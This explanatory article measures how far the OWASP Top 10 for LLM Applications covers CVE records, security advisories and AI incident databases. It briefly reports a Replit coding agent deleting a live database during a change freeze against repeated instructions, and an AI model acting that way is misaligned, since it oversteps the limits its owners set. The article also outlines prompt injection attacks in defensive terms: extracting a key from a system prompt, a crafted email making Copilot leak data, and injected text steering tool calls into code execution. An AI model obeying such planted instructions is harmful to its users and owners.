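# How much of the AI incident record the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications covers

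## Weaknesses, vulnerabilities, incidents and the lists that sort them

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, or LLM Top 10, is a ranked list of security risks in software that runs on large language models (LLMs), the type of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its publisher is the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation best known for an older list about web applications, the Web Top 10. Security teams use the LLM Top 10 as a checklist. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, describe organizations using it to decide which risks to control, test for and audit. A risk missing from the list can easily be left out of all three.

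Public records can help reveal gaps in coverage. Security researchers have recorded software flaws in a central registry since 1999, and several groups began collecting reports of AI systems causing harm in about 2019. The two kinds of record developed separately and count different things, but people use words like "incident" loosely for both.

### Five terms and one stolen key

A weakness is a type of flaw in design or code, such as missing input checks, that can lead to vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is an exploitable flaw in a particular product. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. The failure mode is how the system went wrong, and the harm is any damage that followed.

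A scenario in SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training page for developers, includes all five. A developer writes an API key, a password that one program uses to identify itself to another, into a chatbot's system prompt. This prompt contains the standing instructions that the application sends to the model with every request and does not show to the user. An attacker gets the model to repeat those instructions, copies the key and uses it to access services that the chatbot's owner never meant to expose.

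The weakness here is the exposure of sensitive information to an unauthorized person. The vulnerability is the key in this particular chatbot's prompt, and it exists from the day the chatbot goes live, even if nobody finds it. The failure mode is that the model disclosed its hidden instructions. The incident is the theft and use of the key, and the harm is the resulting damage to the owner, such as an unexpected bill or exposed customer records.

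If the developer spots the key first and removes it, there was a vulnerability but no incident. There can also be an incident without a vulnerability. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of public failures of AI agents (models that act through tools such as email or a database), compares two cases from 2025. In July, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. No attacker was involved. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on the malicious content, but nobody documented harm to a customer. The registry codes the Replit case as realized harm and the Copilot case as demonstrated capability. Some databases count demonstrated attacks as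 incidents and others do not, so anyone who pools their entries needs to know which ones do.

The distinction between failure mode and harm probably matters most for the question of coverage. The LLM Top 10 mostly lists ways a system can go wrong, while news stories mostly describe the resulting damage. A report that a company's chatbot leaked customer records may not explain how it happened. The cause could be an attacker's planted instruction, a search index with too many documents in it, or an ordinary bug in the web server.

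### The registers of software flaws

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains the dictionary of weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). It lists more than 900 types of weakness, each with a number and a description, in a hierarchy from general to specific. The weakness in the chatbot example is CWE-200. CWE-89 is SQL injection, where an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. Most of the dictionary predates LLMs, but MITRE added a type for prompt injection, CWE-1427, in 2024.

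Actual flaws go into Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public register that MITRE also operates. Each record covers one vulnerability and gives its identifier, the affected product and versions, a short description and links. Several hundred organizations write these records, and each assigns identifiers within its own scope. Most are software vendors, and the rest include open-source projects, security firms and national response teams. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security-training company, repeats two examples that OWASP cites: CVE-2025-64513 in Milvus and CVE-2025-69286 in RAGFlow, two products that can fetch documents for a language model. Both flaws have a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and both are failures of ordinary login checks that aren't specific to AI.

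The organization that writes a CVE record may attach a CWE label to it, and many do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes in CVE records. NVD analysts add a severity score, a machine-readable list of affected products and their own CWE label, which they choose from a shortened version of the CWE dictionary. They enter "other" if no label fits, or a placeholder for insufficient information if the description has too little detail to choose a label. A large backlog built up in 2024, so many records have waited a long time for an analyst or never had one.

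GitHub, the code-hosting company, keeps a parallel collection for open-source software, the GitHub Security Advisories. A project's maintainers usually write the advisory. GitHub's staff then review those that concern packages in the main public repositories, such as PyPI for Python, and check the affected versions, the severity and the CWE label. GitHub imports other advisories automatically from the NVD and does not review them. Each advisory has its own identifier, and most also have a CVE number. The same flaw can therefore appear in all three places, so an analyst has to match the copies before counting.

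A CWE label is a judgment, sometimes made by the vendor of the faulty product. Two labelers can disagree about the same flaw, and a label can change later while the CVE number stays the same. Kumar and colleagues cite audits of the NVD that found such inconsistencies were large enough to change the conclusions other researchers drew from the database.

### The ten entries of the LLM Top 10

OWASP's GenAI Security Project, founded by Steve Wilson, makes the list. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems* that Wilson led the latest edition with Rock Lambros while working as chief AI officer of Exabeam, a security company. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with contributing to that edition, but only about 29 respondents scored the candidate risks for importance in the vote behind the ranking, according to Lambros and Wilson. For the first time, OWASP also used incident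 data to set the order, giving it a quarter of the weight.

The first edition came out in August 2023. The cover of the 2025 edition is dated 18 November 2024, which is why some people call it the 2024 list. According to Real Python's reference entry *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2025 edition dropped model theft and added System Prompt Leakage and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. Its entry on Unbounded Consumption still covers one form of model theft, in which attackers copy a model by querying it on a large scale. The third edition, for 2026, came out in the first days of August 2026. It kept all ten categories, moved eight of them and renamed one.

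Not everyone switched at once. The security blogger Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found on 12 August that OWASP's landing page for the project still presented the 2025 list as the latest, while the new one was on a separate resources page.

The definitions below condense those in HackerDNA's guide, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* and a summary SC Media produced in partnership with the OWASP project.

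| 2026 rank | Entry | What it covers | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The application exposes confidential or proprietary data through an unauthorized channel | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires, so a bad output becomes a damaging action | 6 |
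| 4 | Supply Chain | Models, datasets, add-ons or software packages from outside arrive compromised | 3 |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | An adversary corrupts data or the model itself, so that the harmful behavior is built in | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | Nothing limits how much computation a user can trigger, which allows outages, ruinous bills and copying of the model | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | The model produces wrong output that is credible enough for a person or program to act on | 9 |
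| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | An attacker extracts or reconstructs material that the application shows to the model and hides from the user | 7, as System Prompt Leakage |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search that supplies a model with documents let attackers poison results or infer private data | 8 |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | Another component uses the model's output without checking it, for example by running it as code | 5 |

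OWASP traces Excessive Agency to three causes, and HackerDNA gives an example of each: a document-reading tool that can also delete, a read-only feature that connects through an account with permission to change records, and an irreversible action that needs no human approval. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses concerns software that turns each document into a string of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieves the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Many systems search all customers' documents this way and apply access rules afterwards. An outsider can then infer what other customers have stored by measuring the number of results or the response time, without seeing a document.

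Prompt Injection has ranked first in every edition because of how an LLM takes in text. The developer's instructions, the user's question, a retrieved web page and a tool's reply all reach the model as one stream, with nothing to mark which parts it should treat as instructions. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but LLMs have no equivalent safeguard.

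The 2026 edition widens the entry. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by a vendor of security-testing tools, lists three expansions: instructions hidden in images, audio or video; instructions that are stored in a system's long-term memory and affect later sessions; and the greater damage an injection can do when the model controls tools. An attacker can inject instructions without talking to the model, by leaving text in a wiki page or the title of a bug report that somebody's assistant later reads.

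The renamed entry, Hidden Context Exposure, is broader than its predecessor, System Prompt Leakage, which covered the standing instructions. It covers everything the application assembles for the model and keeps from the user, including internal policies it has looked up and technical descriptions of the tools the model can call. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, gives a reason the wider scope matters. His team studied more than 170 deployed assistants and found that an assistant could refuse a direct request for sensitive information and still reveal which tools it had and what its limits were. Meiri works for Akamai, which sells a product against this kind of probing, but his point doesn't depend on the product. SecureFlag adds that exposure becomes a security matter only when the hidden material contains secrets or gives an attacker a real advantage.

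Both changes broaden what the list covers without adding an entry. The same incidents could therefore show better coverage under the 2026 definitions than under the 2025 ones.

The reshuffle also means that entries can be safely compared across editions only by name, not by number. OWASP labels its entries LLM01 to LLM10 by rank, so LLM08 was Vector and Embedding Weaknesses in the 2025 edition and is Hidden Context Exposure in the 2026 edition. Lambros and Wilson, who ran their analysis before the new list came out, combine the old numbers with the new name and write LLM07 for Hidden Context Exposure.

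The ten entries also differ in kind. Improper Output Handling is a weakness in the sense defined above. Prompt Injection is closer to a method of attack, and Sensitive Information Disclosure describes a result. Misinformation needs no attacker, since a model can generate plausible falsehoods without one. OWASP acknowledges this mixture in a diagram that Eric describes, with ways into a system on the outside, final impacts at the center and amplifiers of damage between them. The stolen API key could go under Prompt Injection for how the attacker reached it, Hidden Context Exposure for where it was, or Sensitive Information Disclosure for what was revealed.

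The LLM Top 10 is less directly connected to the registers of flaws than the older Web Top 10. OWASP defines each category of the Web Top 10 by a list of CWEs. For the LLM Top 10, it describes the risks in prose and provides a crosswalk, a table that matches labels in one taxonomy to labels in another, in an appendix to the 2026 edition. Invicti counts nine other frameworks in that appendix, including CWE and the Agentic Top 10, OWASP's separate list for AI agents.

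### The databases of AI harm

The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers alleged harms and near-harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Anyone can submit a published report, and editors group reports about the same event into one incident record. Some records also have labels from optional taxonomies for details such as the system's autonomy and the likely technical cause of the failure.

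AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a broader scope. Its editors select entries by hand from public sources. They include automated systems that few engineers would call AI, and they accept controversies as well as incidents, so a public dispute over a facial recognition scheme may qualify before anyone can identify an injury.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor based on news coverage. Software groups articles about the same event and labels the harm, its severity, the people affected and the place. The monitor includes both incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, in which harm plausibly could have occurred.

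The MIT AI Incident Tracker contains only records from the AIID, relabeled by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. Adding its total to the AIID's would therefore count the same events twice.

None of the four was built with the LLM Top 10 in mind, and their fields reflect that. Kumar and colleagues compared the published schemas and found that none consistently required the details that explain an agent's failure, such as how an attack got in, which tools the system could use and whether a safeguard worked. The AIID's optional labels came closest. Kumar and colleagues recommend their own registry, so they have an interest in this result, but anyone can check the schemas. In practice, anyone assigning one of these records to an OWASP entry has to infer the failure mode from the written account.

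Labeling also cannot account for failures that stay private. A record exists because somebody disclosed a flaw or a journalist wrote about an event, so any share of the records is only a share of what became public. Kumar and colleagues cite as a precedent NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation, whose managers state that its reports cannot be used to estimate how often things go wrong in the air.

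Some of those records lie beyond what OWASP set out to list. A hiring tool that discriminates is a real AI harm, but it may contain no language model and no security flaw. Lambros and Wilson label such cases "out of scope", meaning that they belong under no entry of the taxonomy being tested, and treat that label as a correct classification. This is reasonable for a security list, but a security team that works through the checklist still needs to know whether the ten entries cover what these records contain.

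## How to calculate the share of CVE records that the OWASP Top 10 covers

For web applications, an analyst can estimate coverage from public labels, without reading any incident reports. The Web Top 10 defines each of its categories with a list of CWEs, and it covers a CVE record if the record's CWE label is on any of those lists. The analyst checks every record this way and divides the number covered by the number checked.

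CWE-89, SQL injection, is on the list for Injection. CWE-200, the weakness behind the stolen API key, is on the list for Broken Access Control. If the chatbot's owner had published a CVE record labeled CWE-200, the Web Top 10 would cover it, although the label wouldn't show that a language model was involved. CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write, a memory error) and CWE-1427 (prompt injection) are on none of the lists, so a record labeled with only these weaknesses would count as uncovered.

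MITRE's *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten RC1 (2025)*, on the CWE website, arranges all ten OWASP lists in one hierarchy that anyone can download. It uses the first release candidate (RC1), from November 2025, so it's worth comparing the file with OWASP's final lists before using it.

People already use this method for other purposes, such as predicting the next OWASP Top 10. *Predicting the latest OWASP Top 10 with CVE data*, from the authorization software company AuthZed, matched the CWEs in NVD records published between January 2022 and July 2025 to the categories of the 2021 edition. The same matched records would also give a coverage figure.

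### Two shares that can be far apart

Let *D* be the set of weakness types in the dictionary, and *L* the set of types that appear on at least one category's list. Vertical bars mean "the number of items in". Dictionary coverage is the share of types in the dictionary that the list includes:

$$\text{dictionary coverage} = \frac{|L \cap D|}{|D|}$$

For record coverage, let *R* be the set of records and *W(r)* the set of CWE labels on a record *r*:

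$$\text{record coverage} = \frac{|\{r \in R : W(r) \cap L \neq \emptyset\}|}{|R|}$$

The numerator counts each record once if at least one of its labels is on a list, no matter how many of them are.

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), the introduction to the latest Web Top 10, reports that the ten categories contain 248 CWEs and that MITRE's downloadable dictionary had 968 at the time. The categories therefore cover 248/968, or about 26%, of the dictionary.

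The choice of denominator is debatable. MITRE (2025) counted 943 weaknesses in version 4.17 of the dictionary, which gives almost the same result. It also counted 1,432 entries in total, including categories and other groupings that are not weaknesses themselves, and dividing by that number would give 17%. OWASP's numerator also includes a category, because its list for Software Supply Chain Failures contains CWE-1035, the dictionary's entry for a category in the 2017 Web Top 10.

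The Web Top 10's lists include 26% of the weakness types in the CWE dictionary, but they could cover a much larger share of CVE records. Some types account for tens of thousands of records and others for none, and the lists include several of the most common types. OWASP found 643 distinct CWEs in the CVE records it extracted, so about a third of the dictionary wasn't in use there. The 248 CWEs on the lists therefore make up at most 39% of the types in use.

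### Adding up the 2025 categories

OWASP extracted nearly 220,000 CVE records from Dependency-Check, its tool for finding components with known vulnerabilities. About 175,000, or 80%, had a CWE label. These labeled records are the natural denominator for record coverage, because an analyst can't check an unlabeled record against the lists.

The numerator comes from the "Total CVEs" figure that OWASP prints on the page for each category. *A05:2021* (2021), for example, lists 789 for Security Misconfiguration. The table below uses the 2025 figures for all ten categories as reproduced in a blog post, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), which has the same title as OWASP's introduction. The post gives two different average incidence rates for one category, so anyone who needs exact figures should check them against OWASP's own pages.

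| Web Top 10 category, 2025 | CWEs on its list | Total CVEs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Broken Access Control | 40 | 32,654 |
| Security Misconfiguration | 16 | 1,375 |
| Software Supply Chain Failures | 6 | 11 |
| Cryptographic Failures | 32 | 2,185 |
| Injection | 37 | 62,445 |
| Insecure Design | 39 | 7,647 |
| Authentication Failures | 36 | 7,147 |
| Software or Data Integrity Failures | 14 | 3,331 |
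| Security Logging and Alerting Failures | 5 | 723 |
| Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions | 24 | 3,416 |
| Sum | 249 | 120,934 |

The CWE counts add up to 249, one more than OWASP's stated total, which makes no practical difference. Dividing the sum of the CVE counts by 175,000 gives 69%. This is an upper bound on the share of records covered, because a record with several CWE labels can appear in more than one row.

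For example, the CVE record for Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used Java logging library, has four CWE labels. CWE-20 and CWE-917 are on the list for Injection, CWE-502 is on the list for Software or Data Integrity Failures, and CWE-400 is on no category's list. The sum therefore counts Log4Shell at least twice, while the formula for record coverage counts it once.

The totals alone don't reveal how many records overlap, but they do set limits. If *n₁* to *n₁₀* are the ten totals, and each total counts distinct records, then

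$$\max(n_1, \dots, n_{10}) \;\leq\; \text{covered records} \;\leq\; n_1 + \dots + n_{10}$$

The largest category, Injection, has 62,445 records, so record coverage is between 36% and 69%. It would be 36% only if every record in the other nine categories also had an Injection label, which is very unlikely. Coverage would be 62% if one in ten entries in the sum were repeats, and 55% if one in five were. It is probably in the upper half of the range, but finding the exact figure would require matching individual records, as AuthZed did.

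In the table, only 11 records fall under software supply chain failures, although half the respondents to OWASP's survey chose that category as the top risk. Log4Shell also helps to explain why the number is so low. According to the blog copy, OWASP uses it as an example of a supply chain failure, yet none of Log4Shell's labels is on the list for that category. A CVE record describes the flaw inside the faulty component. The supply chain failure happens at a company that installs the component or doesn't update it, and that company will not usually publish a CVE record about its own slow patching.

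### Common weaknesses outside the ten categories

It's easy to assume that the Web Top 10 covers nearly everything that matters in the CVE register. MITRE's annual ranking of weaknesses offers a way to check. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks types of weakness by how often they appear in a year of CVE records and how severe the resulting vulnerabilities are. Of the 25, 18 are on one of OWASP's lists. Eight of those are under Broken Access Control and six under Injection. The other seven are on no list:

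| Rank in the Top 25 | Weakness | CVE records with known exploitation |
|---:|---|---:|
| 5 | Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 12 |
| 7 | Use after free (CWE-416) | 14 |
| 8 | Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 3 |
| 11 | Classic buffer overflow (CWE-120) | 0 |
| 14 | Stack-based buffer overflow (CWE-121) | 4 |
| 16 | Heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122) | 6 |
| 25 | Allocation of resources without limits (CWE-770) | 0 |

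The first six are memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. An attacker who can control what the program writes, and where, can often take over the machine. Most web applications are written in languages such as JavaScript, Python and Java, which manage memory automatically, so these flaws mostly occur in the browsers, servers and operating systems that the applications run on. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*, which covers Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions, does include a related weakness called NULL pointer dereference, where a program tries to use a memory address that points nowhere.

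CWE-770 describes a program that lets users claim memory, connections or other resources without a limit, which can happen in any programming language. The LLM Top 10 has an entry for a similar problem, Unbounded Consumption.

Attackers have exploited some of the weaknesses that OWASP's lists leave out. The table's right-hand column counts records in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. MITRE's counts from that catalog add up to 123 for the 25 weaknesses, and 39 of those, or 32%, belong to the seven outside OWASP's lists. A record with two labels may again count twice. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2025), which uses the catalog to rank weaknesses, places use after free second and out-of-bounds write third.

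OWASP knows that the Top 10 leaves out memory corruption, which Radboud University's lecture slides, *OWASP Top Ten*, include as an "honourable mention" alongside the ten categories. The omission is reasonable for a list about web applications, but it means that the CVE register is much broader than the list. A low coverage figure could mean that OWASP missed important web flaws or that the register contains a lot of software that isn't a web application. The analyst can't tell which from the ratio without first removing the records that have nothing to do with the web.

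The gaps include more than memory errors. *INDEX CWE*, an independent index of the mappings, lists formula injection (CWE-1236) among the CWEs without a category. In this attack, somebody puts a spreadsheet formula into data that another person later exports and opens. It is an injection attack in the everyday sense, but OWASP's list for Injection doesn't include it.

### How far the labels can be trusted

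The calculation depends on somebody having chosen the right CWE for each record, and one in five records in OWASP's extract, about 45,000, has no CWE. Whether the Top 10 covers those records is unknown. Coverage is at most 69% of labelled records. As a share of all records, that ceiling would be 55% if none of the unlabelled records belonged on a list and 75% if all of them did.

Publishers are labeling a larger share of CVE records themselves. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that they supplied a CWE for 67% of the records in the 2025 dataset, up from 53% a year earlier. Government analysts can label the rest, but they know less about a product than its vendor does.

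A record can also have a label that is too vague to be useful. MITRE sorts weaknesses into four levels, from most abstract to most specific: pillar, class, base and variant. It recommends base or variant labels wherever possible. The only pillar in the 2025 Top 25 is CWE-284, Improper Access Control, which publishers and analysts attached to records 508 times. The label shows that a product failed to restrict access properly, but not how. All 508 labels count as matches because CWE-284 is on the list for Broken Access Control, so vague labeling can raise the coverage figure.

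More precise labeling can lower the covered share. CWE-269, Improper Privilege Management, is on the list for Insecure Design, but one of its more specific children, CWE-250, is on no list. MITRE counted 219 records labeled CWE-269 and 88 labeled CWE-250. If a vendor replaces CWE-269 with the more accurate CWE-250, the record no longer counts as covered, although the flaw hasn't changed.

An analyst could fix this by also accepting any descendant of a CWE on OWASP's lists. But pillars have many descendants, and accepting all those under CWE-284 would put login flaws in Broken Access Control, although OWASP has a separate category for them. MITRE notes in *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A05:2025* that OWASP's mappings include pillars, as well as categories that nobody should use to label a vulnerability, and says it plans to work with OWASP to improve the mappings. Until then, a coverage figure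 should come with its matching rule. The figures above use exact matches.

MITRE also tried to correct the labels. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) describes a review of 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. Software flagged 9,468 of them (24%), from 281 publishers, because their label was too abstract or differed from the one suggested by keywords in the description. MITRE sent each publisher its own flagged records, with additional suggestions from a language model. By November, 170 publishers had responded about 2,459 of the flagged records (26%).

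Publishers confirmed some of the flagged labels and corrected others, but MITRE gives no breakdown, so the 24% figure doesn't show how many labels were wrong. Because the response was low, the people who knew the products best never rechecked most of the doubtful labels. MITRE's staff then reviewed part of the remainder and found that one publisher, with 1,884 records in the flagged set, often labeled the same record with both a specific weakness and its more general parent. They removed the parent labels because each label counted separately in the ranking. Such double labeling would also inflate the sum of OWASP's ten totals whenever the parent and child are in different categories.

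The level of detail in the labels also affects the comparison with the Top 25. In earlier years, MITRE converted every label to the NVD's shortened set of 130 weaknesses. It replaced more specific labels with their nearest ancestor in that set and dropped labels that had none. In 2025 it used the original labels for the first time, and three kinds of buffer overflow entered the ranking separately. This finer division of memory errors is part of the reason that as many as seven of the 25 fall outside the Web Top 10. Counting records avoids this problem here because all the finer labels are outside the lists.

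Finally, a CWE label doesn't always identify a cause. MITRE (2025) writes that CWEs generally describe root causes, but OWASP found a mixture of causes and symptoms when it sorted them into categories. For example, "sensitive data exposure" is a symptom and "misconfiguration" is a cause. OWASP preferred causes where it could, because they are more useful for fixing the problem.

### Why two places go to a survey

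OWASP doesn't choose its categories by counting CVE records. Security companies and other contributors gave it test results for more than 2.8 million applications, and it calculated the share of applications with at least one instance of each type of weakness (CWE). An application with 4,000 instances counted the same as one with four. OWASP used the CVE records to estimate how easy each weakness is to exploit and how much damage it does.

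OWASP did not pick its categories by their number of CVE records, which mostly helps the coverage calculation. If it had picked the categories with the most records, high coverage would be almost guaranteed and we would learn little from it.

Test results, though, contain only flaws that testers can look for, and mostly those that automated tools can find. Researchers have to discover a type of flaw, develop a test for it, and build that test into tools that run on thousands of applications. OWASP says that this can take years, and that some important risks may never be testable this way. So it fills eight of the ten places from the data and the other two from a survey of security practitioners.

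Security Logging and Alerting Failures was included because of the survey. If an application doesn't record failed logins, an attacker can guess passwords for months without anyone noticing, but a scanner outside the application can't easily see what its logs contain. Software Supply Chain Failures was the clear favorite in the survey, and OWASP says it rarely appears in the test data because it is hard to test for. Together, the two categories have 734 entries in the table above, or 0.6% of the sum, so removing both would barely change record coverage.

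I would not conclude from this that they are useless. -->

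## Coverage of security advisories for LLM software

OWASP describes the LLM Top 10 in prose, so an analyst has to read each record to judge whether the list covers it. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) did this for 100 GitHub Security Advisories in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, the closest equivalent to the CVE calculation.

In their data, the 2025 edition covered between 81 and 84 of the 100 advisories. About a quarter of these count as covered only because of the Supply Chain entry, which the annotators applied very broadly.

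### How the study chose its advisories

Shifat and colleagues found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 that matched keywords such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp" (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools). A keyword match doesn't prove that the software has much to do with language models, so one author looked up each of the 133 affected packages and a second checked the results.

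The team counted a package as LLM-associated if it would lose its main purpose without LLM support. This group had 84 packages and 226 advisories. Another 16 packages, with 34 advisories, were general tools that often appear alongside models, such as vector databases. The team dropped the remaining 33 packages, with 35 advisories, because they had at most a weak connection to LLMs.

This sorting was manual because GitHub advisories have no field for whether the software contains a language model. About two-thirds of the 295 advisories were rated high or critical in the severity field.

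The team then drew a random sample of 100 from the remaining 260 advisories. Two authors independently read each one and assigned every entry of the 2025 LLM Top 10 that applied, or "miscellaneous" if none did. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.76, about three-quarters of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that is less sensitive to rare labels, was 0.95. They settled disagreements by discussion.

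| Entry | Advisories | Most frequent CWEs alongside it |
|---|---:|---|
| Supply Chain | 44 | OS command injection (9), missing authentication (6) |
| Excessive Agency | 20 | Command injection (8), OS command injection (5) |
| Prompt Injection | 18 | Command injection (5), cross-site scripting (4) |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 17 | None more than 3 times |
| Unbounded Consumption | 17 | Allocation of resources without limits (5) |
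| Improper Output Handling | 12 | Command injection (4), OS command injection (3) |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 7 | Deserialization of untrusted data (4) |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 1 | None more than 3 times |
| System Prompt Leakage | 0 | |
| Misinformation | 0 | |

The last two entries have no advisories, which is unsurprising because an advisory usually tells a package's users to install a fixed version. A company whose chatbot leaks its system prompt can rewrite the prompt without telling anyone, and a package maintainer can't release a patch for a model's false answer. Shifat and colleagues also caution that the zeros may reflect what people report rather than an absence of risk.

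### Working out how many advisories fit no entry

The coverage figure depends on the number of miscellaneous advisories. Shifat and colleagues don't give that number in their article, but their other totals narrow it down.

The eight entries that appear in the sample have 136 labels between them. The article counts 63 advisories with a single label and 37 with several. If *m* is the number of miscellaneous advisories, then 63 − *m* advisories have exactly one OWASP label, and the 37 with several must share the rest:

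$$136 - (63 - m) = 73 + m$$

Each of the 37 has at least two labels, and seven have at least three because they combine Prompt Injection, Improper Output Handling and Excessive Agency. The 37 therefore have at least 81 labels in total, and *m* is at least 8.

The article also counts how often each pair of entries occurs together, and these counts add up to 74. An advisory with two labels contributes one pair, while three labels make three pairs, four make six and five make ten. If *aₖ* is the number of advisories with *k* labels, then

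$$a_2 + a_3 + a_4 + a_5 = 37$$

$$a_2 + 3a_3 + 6a_4 + 10a_5 = 74$$

$$2a_2 + 3a_3 + 4a_4 + 5a_5 = 73 + m$$

Given the pair counts, no advisory can have six labels, and at most one can have five. With those limits, the whole-number solutions give values of *m* between 16 and 19. For example, *m* would be 19 if 20 advisories had two labels, 16 had three and one had four.

The OWASP Top 10 therefore covers 81% to 84% of the sampled advisories. Because of sampling error, the figure for all 260 advisories could be about six percentage points higher or lower.

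This is higher than the 36% to 69% for the Web Top 10, but the two figures aren't comparable. The CVE register includes browsers and operating systems, whereas Shifat and colleagues removed unrelated packages before labeling. Their annotators could also use judgment where the CVE method requires an exact match.

The article doesn't describe the 16 to 19 advisories that fit no entry. They are probably ordinary flaws in the software around the model. Among all 295 advisories, cross-site scripting appears 19 times and path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, appears 18 times. Either can occur in a chat application without involving the model.

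### How much depends on Supply Chain

Supply Chain has more than twice as many advisories as any other entry. It also covers the widest variety of flaws, with advisories involving 37 of the 55 CWEs in the sample.

The Supply Chain entry appears in 32 of the 74 pairs. Given the same totals, this means that between 20 and 25 advisories have only the Supply Chain label. Without this entry, coverage would fall to between 57% and 62%.

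There's a good argument for leaving at least some of them out. OWASP's Supply Chain entry is about models, datasets, add-ons and packages that arrive compromised. The weaknesses most often found alongside it in this sample, OS command injection and missing authentication, are usually programming mistakes. A mistake in a package does become a supply chain problem for a company that installs it. But every advisory in the sample is about a package that other people install, so this reasoning would put all 100 under Supply Chain and make coverage 100%.

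The annotators evidently used a narrower rule, since they left the label off 56 advisories. The article's one-sentence definition of the entry doesn't make clear which advisories qualify. All nine advisories with the CWE for OS command injection have the Supply Chain label, but only five of the 11 with the CWE for command injection do. OS command injection is a specific form of command injection, so the type of flaw can't explain the difference.

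By contrast, the Web Top 10's supply chain category has only 11 CVE records, because CWE labels describe only the faulty component. A human reader can take the point of view of the company installing the software, and almost any flaw then counts as a supply chain problem. Neither number is a good guide to how common supply chain attacks are.

Under a stricter reading, only advisories about tampered packages or malicious model files would count as Supply Chain. Some of the others might fit another entry, so coverage would probably be between 57% and 84%.

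### What the two kinds of label leave out

One of the Supply Chain advisories, GHSA-793v-gxfp-9q9h, concerns spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to the text-processing library spaCy. Programs often build prompts from templates with blanks to fill in. An attacker who can write part of a template may be able to include an expression that the template software runs as code. In spacy-llm, this allowed an attacker to run any code.

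The attacker got in through a prompt template, but neither of the advisory's labels shows this. Its CWE, CWE-94 (code injection), is correct but doesn't show that the flaw involved a prompt. MITRE's dictionary also has a more specific label for template software, CWE-1336. The OWASP label, Supply Chain, gives users a reason to check which packages they have installed, but it doesn't identify the faulty code.

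The OWASP labels are more informative for GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf, which Shifat and colleagues use to show how several risks combine. The attacker's text enters the prompt and influences the arguments the model gives to a tool. The software then passes those arguments, without checking them properly, to a component that executes them.

Prompt Injection describes the first step, Improper Output Handling describes the missing check, and Excessive Agency describes the model's access to the component. A CWE for command injection would describe only the last part, where untrusted text becomes a command. But it would be more useful to the programmer fixing the code, because none of the three OWASP labels identifies the kind of command involved.

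The same sequence appears in GHSA-6f6r-m9pv-67jw, an advisory for a different product that uses the Model Context Protocol. Such combinations explain why 37 advisories have several labels, but they don't increase the share of records covered.

### The weaknesses MITRE has written for AI

Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding flaw specific to LLMs. The three most common CWEs in the 295 advisories are also common in other software: code injection (24), command injection (22) and deserialization of untrusted data (22), where a program rebuilds objects from a file or message without checking that they are safe.

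MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a selection from the CWE dictionary published in April 2026, lists four AI-specific weaknesses, out of 944 weaknesses in the dictionary at the time. The right-hand column below gives the nearest match for each in the LLM Top 10, judging by the definitions.

| CWE | Weakness | Nearest LLM Top 10 entry |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | A recognition system mishandles input that somebody has altered to fool it | None for an ordinary image classifier |
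| CWE-1426 | A product doesn't properly check what a generative model produces | Improper Output Handling |
| CWE-1427 | A product builds prompts in a way that stops the model from telling user input from the developer's instructions | Prompt Injection |
| CWE-1434 | A generative model's settings cause too many wrong or unexpected outputs | Misinformation, in part |

The three labels for generative models are recent. MITRE introduced CWE-1427 in November 2024, and the CWE Program (2025) announced CWE-1434 the following September, during the period that Shifat and colleagues studied.

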